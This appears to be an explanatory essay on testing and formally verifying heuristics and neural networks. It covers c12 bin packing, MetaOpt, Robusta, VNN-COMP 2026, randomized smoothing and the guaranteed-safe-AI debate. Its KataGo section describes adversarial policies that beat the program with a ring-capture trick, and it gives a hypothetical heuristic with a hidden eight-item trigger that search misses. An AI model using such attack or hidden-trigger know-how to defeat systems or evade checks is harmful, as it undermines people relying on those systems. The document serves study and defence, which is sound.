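| RAISE, radius 0.005 | 2.79% | 3.40% | 1.01% | 0.27% | 2.64% | 2.02% |
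| RAISE, radius 0.010 | 1.67% | 2.76% | 2.06% | 0.35% | 2.80% | 1.93% |

RAISE did better than EoH on average at every radius, but it clearly beat Best Fit at only one of the four. Even at that radius, Best Fit was ahead on three of the five distributions. The best radius is obvious only from the results on the new distributions, which a designer would not have in advance. Liu and colleagues call the method an engineering approximation. It guarantees nothing even within the radius, because the search may miss the worst load.

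### Monitoring and operating limits

If nobody can predict the shift, a user can watch for it. The workshop could record the size of every incoming item and raise an alarm when one is smaller than 20. If a tenth of new items are that small, the first 29 have a 95% chance of including at least one. The workshop could also simulate Best Fit on the same orders and switch to it for later ones if c12 performs worse. Monitoring in these ways limits how long the losses continue but doesn't recover the bars already cut.

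The workshop has to know which features to watch, and for c12 the code makes this fairly easy. For a network that reads scans, a hospital might track the patients' ages and the type of scanner, and miss a change in something else that the network relies on. Tracking errors directly avoids this problem, but the right diagnosis may not be known for months, and small changes are hard to detect. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the hospital can expect six errors in 300 checked scans instead of three. But even if the rate stayed at 1%, there would be six or more errors about 8% of the time. More sensitive alarms also produce more false alarms. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about a dozen in 250 working days.

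Another option is to declare an operating domain, a list of conditions under which people may use the heuristic, and to use a fallback in all other conditions. A car maker might allow its system to drive only on dry roads in daylight. The maker has to know in advance which conditions matter, and the car has to recognise them on the road. The tests must also cover the whole domain, including unusual cases.

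The obvious domain for c12, loads of at least 90 items with sizes from 20 to 100, excludes the failure on items of size 1 but still allows a load on which c12 uses twice as many bins as Best Fit. If a customer orders 100 items of size 70, Best Fit puts two in each bin, with 10 units to spare, and uses 50 bins. c12 opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 10, so it uses 100. The workshop could also limit how many items in a load have similar sizes, but it would know to add that rule only after discovering this failure.

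## Searching on purpose for inputs where the heuristic fails

A workshop can search for bad loads itself, for example by hill climbing, instead of waiting for a customer to order 100 items of size 70. A program starts with a random load, changes the size of one item, and keeps the change if it makes c12 do worse relative to Best Fit. After many such steps, it may reach a load like those 100 items of size 70. Random testing would practically never produce that load, because the probability that 100 random sizes from 20 to 100 are all 70 is about 10⁻¹⁹¹.

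Such a load disproves the claim that c12 never uses over 10% more bins than Best Fit, and anyone can confirm this by running both rules on it. But because the search steers towards bad loads, finding 400 bad loads among the 1,000 it tried does not mean that c12 will fail on 40% of loads in use.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Suppose a version of c12 works normally unless the first eight items have eight particular sizes, in which case it gives every later item its own bin. There are about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ possible openings, so a million guesses would have less than one chance in a billion of finding the fault. Hill climbing would do no better, because getting seven of the eight sizes right has no visible effect. Random sampling would miss the fault too, but 300 random loads without a failure still limit the failure rate to 1%, whereas a million steps of hill climbing without a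 failure limit neither the failure rate nor the worst case. Only a complete search, which rules out failures even on inputs it didn't try, can do that, and such a search amounts to a proof.

### MetaOpt and Microsoft's traffic routing

Hill climbing treats the heuristic as a black box. If the tester can write the heuristic down as a mathematical problem, a solver can use its structure to find much worse inputs. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, present a tool for this called MetaOpt. It looks for the allowed input I that maximises

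optimum(I) − heuristic(I)

where both terms measure how good the solution is.

Their main case is demand pinning, a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route traffic on its wide-area network. It sends every small demand along its shortest path, then runs an optimiser on the remaining demands. Suppose node 1 has 100 units to send to node 2 and 50 to send to node 3, and node 2 has 100 units to send to node 3. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from 1 to 3 can carry 50. If demand pinning counts 50 as small, it sends those 50 units through node 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand. The network then carries 150 units in total, whereas it would carry all 250 if the 50 units took the longer route.

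Finding such demands in a large network means solving an optimisation problem that contains other optimisation problems, which standard solvers can't do directly. The optimum causes no difficulty, because making the gap as large as possible already requires the best possible routing. But the gap also grows when the heuristic carries less traffic, so a solver could exaggerate it by leaving unserved some larger demands that demand pinning would actually serve. MetaOpt prevents this with extra equations that only the heuristic's real result can satisfy. One version uses the "dual" of a linear routing problem. Every solution to the dual gives an upper limit on the traffic that the network can carry, and a routing that reaches such a limit must be optimal. MetaOpt therefore requires the heuristic's second step to reach one.

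On Cogentco, a network with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which the gap was 33.9% of the total link capacity. Real traffic is mostly local, and when Namyar and colleagues restricted the search to mostly local demands, the gap was still 33.4%. Demands that cause a large gap therefore don't have to look unusual, but the search doesn't show how often they occur.

These figures are lower limits on the worst case, because MetaOpt can miss worse inputs when it divides large networks into parts and considers only a few possible sizes for each demand. In tests against random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing, it still found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as those found by the next best method. Testers who can't describe an opaque system mathematically may have to rely on these other methods, and could then greatly underestimate the worst case.

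Namyar and colleagues also used the bad inputs to improve demand pinning. It did worst when small demands had to travel a long way, because each one used up capacity on many links. So they changed the rule to pin a small demand only if its path is short, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller in one setting.

Another repair did not work as well. It ran demand pinning alongside a second heuristic, which splits the demands at random into groups, and used the better result each time. This reduced the gap on Cogentco by only 6%, even though the two heuristics fail on different inputs, because MetaOpt found demands that triggered the weaknesses of both. A workshop that uses Best Fit as a fallback for c12 could have the same problem, because some loads may be bad for both rules.

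First-fit decreasing sorts items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. In one small case, sets of items that fit into six bins, MetaOpt found a set for which this heuristic needs eight, and proved that no such set needs more. Mathematicians had already proved this limit, but only after decades of work.

### Using bad inputs to design a better heuristic

FunSearch, the system that found c12, normally scores programs on random inputs. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) tested whether FunSearch would produce more robust programs if its language model was also given inputs on which the existing heuristic fails. Their system, Robusta, starts with the demand pinning heuristic and uses MetaOpt to find inputs on which it performs badly. Robusta groups these inputs into regions where the heuristic fails in similar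 ways and compares the heuristic's decisions with the optimal ones. A language model turns these comparisons into suggestions, then writes a separate heuristic for each region.

For example, one region contains a few large demands that share busy links with many small ones. Demand pinning routes the small demands first and leaves too little capacity for the large ones. The new rule for this region routes the large demands first. It is slower and its mistakes can be worse, so an operator would use it only for traffic like this.

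Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta with ordinary FunSearch on a network of 20 nodes and 30 links, using 1,500 inputs that the language model had not seen. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the gap from the optimum as a share of demand pinning's largest gap.

| Method | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 14% | 2.07% |
| Robusta | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The largest gap was 28 times smaller with Robusta, and the running time was about the same. On a network with 196 nodes, demand pinning's worst gap was 46%, and a rule designed on a smaller network reduced it to 27% without any changes to the rule. In the TAILOR experiments, worst-case feedback from small instances did not reliably improve results on larger ones, so this success may not extend to other problems.

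A more serious limitation is that Karimi and colleagues generated bad inputs only for demand pinning. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the heuristic, and the language model could not write one for each new program. In the experiment, Robusta's rules avoided many of demand pinning's failures, but they may have other failures that nobody searched for.

### From one bad input to a proved limit

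A search can also help prove how bad a heuristic's worst case must be. In *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026), FunSearch writes programs that generate bad inputs for existing heuristics. People then simplify the best programs and look for a pattern they can prove.

One target was Best Fit when the items arrive in random order. Each program produced a list of item sizes, and its score was the average number of bins Best Fit used over 10,000 random orders, divided by the optimal number. FunSearch found a list with a score of 1.497. The list contained many repeated sizes, which suggested a simpler list with only two sizes.

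For bins of capacity 42, an example is six items of size 7 and seven items of size 6. The optimal packing puts the 7s in one bin and the 6s in another, filling both exactly. Any packing with two bins must fill both, because the items add up to 84. But no mixture of 6s and 7s adds up to 42, so a packing that mixes them in any bin needs at least three bins. Best Fit puts the first six items in the same bin, since any six will fit. The chance that these are all the same size is

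(1 + 7) / 1,716 ≈ 0.5%

because there are 1,716 ways to choose six of the 13 items, one of which consists of 7s and seven of 6s. Best Fit therefore needs at least three bins in about 99.5% of orders.

The same argument works for m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m, with a bin capacity of m(m + 1). As m grows, the chance of avoiding a mixture approaches zero, so the average number of bins is at least 1.5 times the optimum in the limit. The previous best proved ratio was 1.3. An ordinary local search also found a bad list, scoring 1.478, but its 13 sizes had no obvious pattern to generalise. The new result concerns loads that fit into two bins, where one extra bin is a large share of the total, so it does not show that Best Fit wastes a third of its bins on long loads.

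Nikoleit and colleagues used this method on three other problems. They proved new limits for a knapsack algorithm and a form of clustering. In the third problem, placing fuel along a circular route, they found an input on which a heuristic did 4.65 times worse than the optimum, although the conjectured limit was 2. The heuristic appeared to do even worse on larger inputs, but the researchers could not prove that this trend continues.

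For some other heuristics, the search found no inputs as bad as those already known. Treating those failed searches as evidence that the heuristics were safe would have been a mistake.

### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and can capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, is much stronger than the best human players. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo uses this network to look ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

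Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo using only legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started out playing at random and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones with more search. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

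The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this version and got a new adversary, which won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

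Training this cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It loses to human amateurs. One of its developers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against a new version that used 32 visits. By the formula for clean samples, its chance of winning was at most 6%. This limit was correct for the old adversary, but after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits.

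*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture was causing the vulnerability. The table includes results from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work.

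| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
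| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 72% comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But at 10 million visits, a single move can take over an hour, so more search is not a practical fix.

The defences worked well against the adversaries that the program had trained on, and the separately trained adversary nearly always lost to the nine-round version when it searched more. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used for the program it attacked, and it was very effective when the program used 512 visits, which is still enough for superhuman play. Most of the successful adversaries used variations of the same ring. The programs had to learn about each variation separately, although a person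 who understands the trick can handle them all. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary that used it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits.

The nine-round experiment shows that an unsuccessful search can make a defence look stronger than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did relatively poorly against the latest version of KataGo, but the ninth adversary beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues think the adversaries from those three rounds had got stuck during training.

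KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was still good evidence of how it would do against similar opponents. Players had used the program for years, apparently without discovering the ring attack. A bad input matters much more when someone can choose to use it. A Go player who knows the ring attack can use it in every game, whereas no customer gains anything by sending the workshop 100 items of size 70.

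*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without first training an opponent, for situations where a game-playing system does badly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) tests models that generate chess moves. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. One attack picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the move that makes a probe least accurate at reading the board position from the model's internal activity. Random legal moves provide a baseline.

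### Coverage measures

When a search finds nothing, testers want to know how thorough it was. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that ran at least once during testing. But a line that ran may still be wrong for other inputs. For example, a single random load of 1,000 items will almost certainly use all eleven cases in c12's list of scores. That covers the scoring rule completely, but it doesn't show that c12 uses twice as many bins as Best Fit on 100 items of size 70.

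Even for ordinary programs, coverage is a weak guide to how many faults a set of tests will find. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes planted small faults in five large programs and compared how many of them 31,000 sets of tests found. Larger sets had higher coverage and found more faults, but among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was only low to moderate.

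Code coverage is almost useless for a typical neural network, because a single input runs nearly all the code. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Later measures divide each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count outputs outside that range.

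Most of these measures look at neurons one at a time, but a failure can depend on a combination of them. For example, a network might misclassify a scan only when two neurons are both active. If one test activates the first neuron and another activates the second, both count as covered, even if no test activates them together. Two tests could be enough for 100% coverage of 100 neurons, although neurons that are each active or inactive have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

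The evidence that high coverage predicts fewer failures is poor. Yizhen Dong and colleagues examined 100 networks in 2019 and found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues modified standard methods of generating inputs that cause failures to also increase neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, and the inputs looked less natural. Testers can still use low coverage to choose which parts of a network to try next, but I would give high coverage almost no weight as evidence of safety.

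Planting faults is a more direct way to test a search. A tester could make 100 altered copies of c12, each with a different fault, and count how many the search finds. If it finds only 60, its failure to find a fault in the original is weak evidence that the original has none. If it finds all 100, that failure is stronger evidence that the original has no faults of the same kind, but the search could still miss a fault that depends on the exact sizes of the first eight items.

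## Proving a property for every input in a region

A neural network that accepts any number between 0 and 1 has too many possible inputs to test them all. But the network is also a formula, and formal verification software can sometimes use that formula to prove that the network meets a specification for every input in the range.

Most verifiers work on networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Two of them are enough for an example that anyone can check by hand:

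y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6.

### Bounds and case splitting

The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step through the network. The first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the second ReLU also gives a number between 0 and 1. Their difference, y, therefore lies between −1 and 1, which is true but too loose to prove the specification. For y to reach 1, the first ReLU would have to give 1, which requires x = 1, and the second would have to give 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. The bounds include this impossible combination because the method calculates each unit's range separately, without using the fact that both units receive the same x.

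A better method keeps x in the calculation and encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The first ReLU is simply x here, because x is never negative. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least z/2 and at most (z + 1)/2. With z = 2x − 1, the second ReLU is at least x − 0.5 and at most x, so

x − x ≤ y ≤ x − (x − 0.5)

and y lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves the specification. The choice of lines matters. The constant 0 is also a valid lower line for the second ReLU, but it gives only y ≤ x, which allows values up to 1. Modern verifiers adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the result.

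Case splitting gives the same answer. For x up to 0.5, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x and rises from 0 to 0.5. For larger x, it gives 2x − 1, so y = 1 − x and falls back to 0. In deep networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs usually add up from layer to layer, making the bounds from the lines alone too loose to prove the specification. The verifier then splits a unit into its two cases, calculates new bounds for each, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. It stops when it proves every case, finds an input that breaks the specification, or runs out of time.

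Every unit that can switch within the region may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these separately because many units never switch and one good bound can settle many cases at once. But probably no method can always avoid the exponential growth.

The reason is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds, so a network with one such unit per condition can add up the failures. The two-unit network outputs 0 at both ends of its input range and a positive number everywhere in between, so requiring its output to be 0 forces the input to be 0 or 1. A second total adds up the outputs of one copy of this network for each variable.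 A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both totals can be 0 at once could also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly.

This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four tools solved all 100 test problems built from 3-SAT in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each.

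### From aircraft advisories to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and introduced a verifier called Reluplex. It adapts the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear optimisation problems. Reluplex lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only when repairs aren't enough.

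Katz and colleagues tried this kind of proof on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses among five advisories. One specification is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

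The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property for 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Most of the counterexamples break the rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score of the five advisories when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Breaking this rule is a fault, but a much less serious one than steering towards another aircraft.

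The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 valid counterexamples, and gave no correct answer for the other 209 problems. The table shows some of its results.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
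| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid optimisation | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet they account for more than a third of the winner's unsolved problems. They use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs.

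The 94% figure does not measure how often verification succeeds in general, because the 3,373 problems are not a random sample of what a user might want to prove. Several benchmarks excluded problems that a simple method could already solve, and others included easy ones.

### Errors in the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check because the competition does not require tools to output their proofs. The organisers accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

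This makes one result in the competition difficult to interpret. ACT, which came tenth in the main track, claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted these claims, but the benchmark's designers had already removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so the benchmark is a poor test for false proofs. ACT also received penalties for 10 answers elsewhere. The extra proofs may be correct, but a sceptical user would want a separate program to check them. Ladner and colleagues name written proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

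Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One uses problems with known answers, built from 3-SAT. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on SoundnessBench. A tool can be penalized for a missing or invalid counterexample as well as for "proving" something false. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties in the main track, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it returned.

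Some tools also report properties as verified without a proof. SobolBox searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found are within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that this method is not sound. For networks too large for their exact methods, NNV and n2v can use conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. A buyer who is told that a network was checked with a verifier therefore needs to ask which method the verifier used.

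Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It finished second and received no penalties on thousands of problems. That record is impressive, but it comes from tests and does not prove that Vibecheck is always correct.

### Proofs around individual images

Many of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that the network keeps the same label when someone changes a given image slightly. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If each can change by up to 2 in either direction, the region contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, different images, which is too many to test individually.

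Even so, the proof covers only images close to one tested picture, out of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size. A photograph of the same dog taken a second later will almost certainly be outside the region. Local robustness is strong evidence that an attacker who makes tiny changes to a known picture will fail, but it provides little evidence about new pictures.

Researchers combine the proofs with ordinary testing by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves the label stable. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make verification easier. One network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 levels. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures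 were 57.2% and 35.5%, so the extra protection can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy.

The proof for each image is exact, but the 66.0% is a sample average. By Hoeffding's inequality, its 95% margin for new images from the same source is about 1.4 percentage points. A user can run the verifier on a new image to check whether its label is stable, but a stable label may still be wrong because a network can give every image in a region the same incorrect label.

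### Randomized smoothing

Exact verifiers need the network's weights and often don't scale well to large networks. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it also works on systems whose weights are hidden. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

To classify an image, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and takes the network's most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives a certain label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then this label remains the most common one for every image within a distance of

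R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst possible network with the same p. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The label loses probability fastest if the network gives it to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the image moves straight towards that boundary. If 99% of the copies are on the label's side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the centre of the cloud, and the label keeps its majority until the centre crosses it. For any other network with the same p, the label keeps its majority for at least that distance.

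The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 1.16 allows every number to change by about 5 levels out of 255. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the size VGGNet16 uses, the same radius allows every number to change by less than one level.

The formula is proven, but the user has to estimate p from a sample. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.99, by the same calculation as for the workshop's 299 clean loads. The user should first choose the label from a separate small batch, so that the same copies do not both select and support it. Unlike an exact proof, the certificate still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Reaching the same bound with 99.9% confidence requires 688 copies.

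At a fixed noise level, the number of copies needed rises quickly with the radius. Doubling the radius would require p to be about 0.9999984, and showing this at 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million copies with the same label. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the copies harder to recognise. The certificate covers the majority vote, not the original network, so the user has to run the network many times for each answer in actual use.

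### Using verification to test generalization

A verifier can also help to examine how a network behaves far from the training data, for example by comparing independently trained networks. Suppose the training data contain only values of x from 0 to 0.5, and the right answer there is x. The two-unit network fits these data perfectly, and so does the simpler network y = ReLU(x). A verifier can join the two into one larger network with a shared input and search for an x between 0 and 1 at which their outputs differ by at least 0.5, and it will find one. By repeating the search with other thresholds, it can establish that the largest difference is 1, at x = 1. The tester can then conclude, without knowing the right answer, that at least one network must be wrong at that point.

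In the full method, a tester trains many networks from different random starting points and uses a verifier to measure the largest disagreement between each pair. The tester then discards the quarter of the networks that disagree most with the others, and repeats this until the rest largely agree. The method relies on correct networks resembling each other and faulty ones tending to be wrong in different ways. In experiments on simple control tasks, a controller for internet traffic and networks that learned arithmetic, it worked well for picking networks that did well on unfamiliar ranges of inputs.

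Networks with the same design and training data can easily share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are correct. For example, if the right answer falls again beyond x = 0.5 but nearly all the networks have learned ReLU(x), the method discards the two-unit network, the only one that is right.

Another method gives a bound on the error. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace applied it to a neural network for an aircraft function. The tester divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. Where the proof fails, the tester collects or generates more data and divides the region further.

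Such a bound has to cover inputs between the data points, so the tester needs to know something about the right answers there. Suppose the right answer at x = 0.25 is 0.25, and the tester knows that the right answer changes by at most as much as x does. Between x = 0.2 and x = 0.3, the right answer then lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The verifier proves that the two-unit network's output also stays between 0.2 and 0.3, so its error is at most 0.1.

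Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 100 regions instead of ten reduces the limit to 0.01. But with five inputs, dividing each range into 100 would produce 10 billion regions, so Clavière recommends the approach for functions with few inputs and clear limits. The tester also has to justify the assumption about how fast the right answer can change, for example from the physics of the aircraft.

### What a correct proof can leave out

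The proof that c12 never overfills a bin holds even for the load of 100 items of size 70, where c12 uses twice as many bins as Best Fit, because the specification doesn't limit waste.

In other cases, the specification doesn't accurately express what people want. One of the competition's sentence classifiers is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers took a sentence, generated reworded versions, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right label to every point in the smallest box that contains these lists. But a new rewording can fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also leaves out the language model, which is far larger and more opaque than the classifier.

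A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove a property that the deployed program does not have, because the program rounds its results. If a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and later subtracts it, the output in exact arithmetic equals the input. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so an input of 1 gives 0 and an input of 5 gives 8. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find misclassified images inside regions that a verifier had certified as safe.

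Rounding also complicates the competition. Until 2026, the rules accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases might still give different results on other software.

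The program around the network can also undermine a proof. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give the example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line and decides how much to change its sideways speed. Using Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean, they proved that the car stays on the road if three conditions hold. The crosswind must never change by more than 1 unit per time step, the sensor must never be off by more than 0.25 metres, and whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output must satisfy

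−1.25 < output + 2 × (current reading) − (previous reading) < 1.25

A verifier can check the last condition, but the program converts distances from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1 before passing them to the network. The verifier therefore has to work with limits such as 0.09375 and 0.90625, which a road engineer can't readily interpret. People usually write the specification separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and have to judge informally whether the versions match. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link these proofs. Their tool, Vehicle, lets a user write the specification once, in metres, and translates it for all three.

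A small mismatch can be dangerous even though the proof about the network is still correct. If the car was at the centre and is now 1 metre to the left, counting left as positive, the condition requires an output between −3.25 and −0.75, which steers it back. If the program passes the two readings in the wrong order, the condition only requires an output between −0.25 and 2.25, so the network may steer the car further left.

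Even if the software has no mistakes, the proof depends on assumptions about the wind and the sensor. Ice could make the sensor's reading wrong by half a metre, which exceeds the assumed limit of 0.25 metres, and the theorem would then not apply. The car maker can support that limit only with measurements and knowledge of how sensors fail.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to powerful AI systems. They want such systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion and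 the limits on wind and sensor errors, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

The world model only has to include everything that could really happen and matters to the specification, so it can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a proof that allows the wind to change by 1 unit is still valid if the wind never changes by more than 0.8 units. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

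The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In April 2025, nine teams were starting on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by Thomas Morstyn, aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. The grid is a promising application because engineers already have good equations for power flows and clear limits on voltage and current. Morstyn considers the lack of rigorous safeguards the main obstacle to using such AI in industry.

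Critics doubt that the approach can work outside such areas. To prove that a chatbot's medical advice will not harm anyone, a verifier would need a world model that covers human biology and how patients respond to advice, as well as accurate information about each patient. Nobody has such a model. Even chip designers, whose products are built to behave like exact logic, formally verify only parts of their designs. Network size is another obstacle, since the largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters and many language models have billions.

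Supporters respond that testing is inadequate when someone is looking for the system's weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed. They also expect AI systems to do much of the work of writing proofs and verified software, so that formal methods would take far less human effort. The proof also doesn't always have to cover the network. As with the Lean proofs in mathematics, a user could accept a program from an opaque model if the program comes with a proof that it meets its specification.

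The case for proofs is strongest for software, where the specification can refer to things inside the computer. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory needs assumptions about the hardware, but no model of human behaviour. A proof of safety against a virus or a manipulative conversation depends on the accuracy of a world model that nobody yet knows how to write. A more limited proof can still be useful, such as one showing that a laboratory machine never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, but the list may be incomplete.

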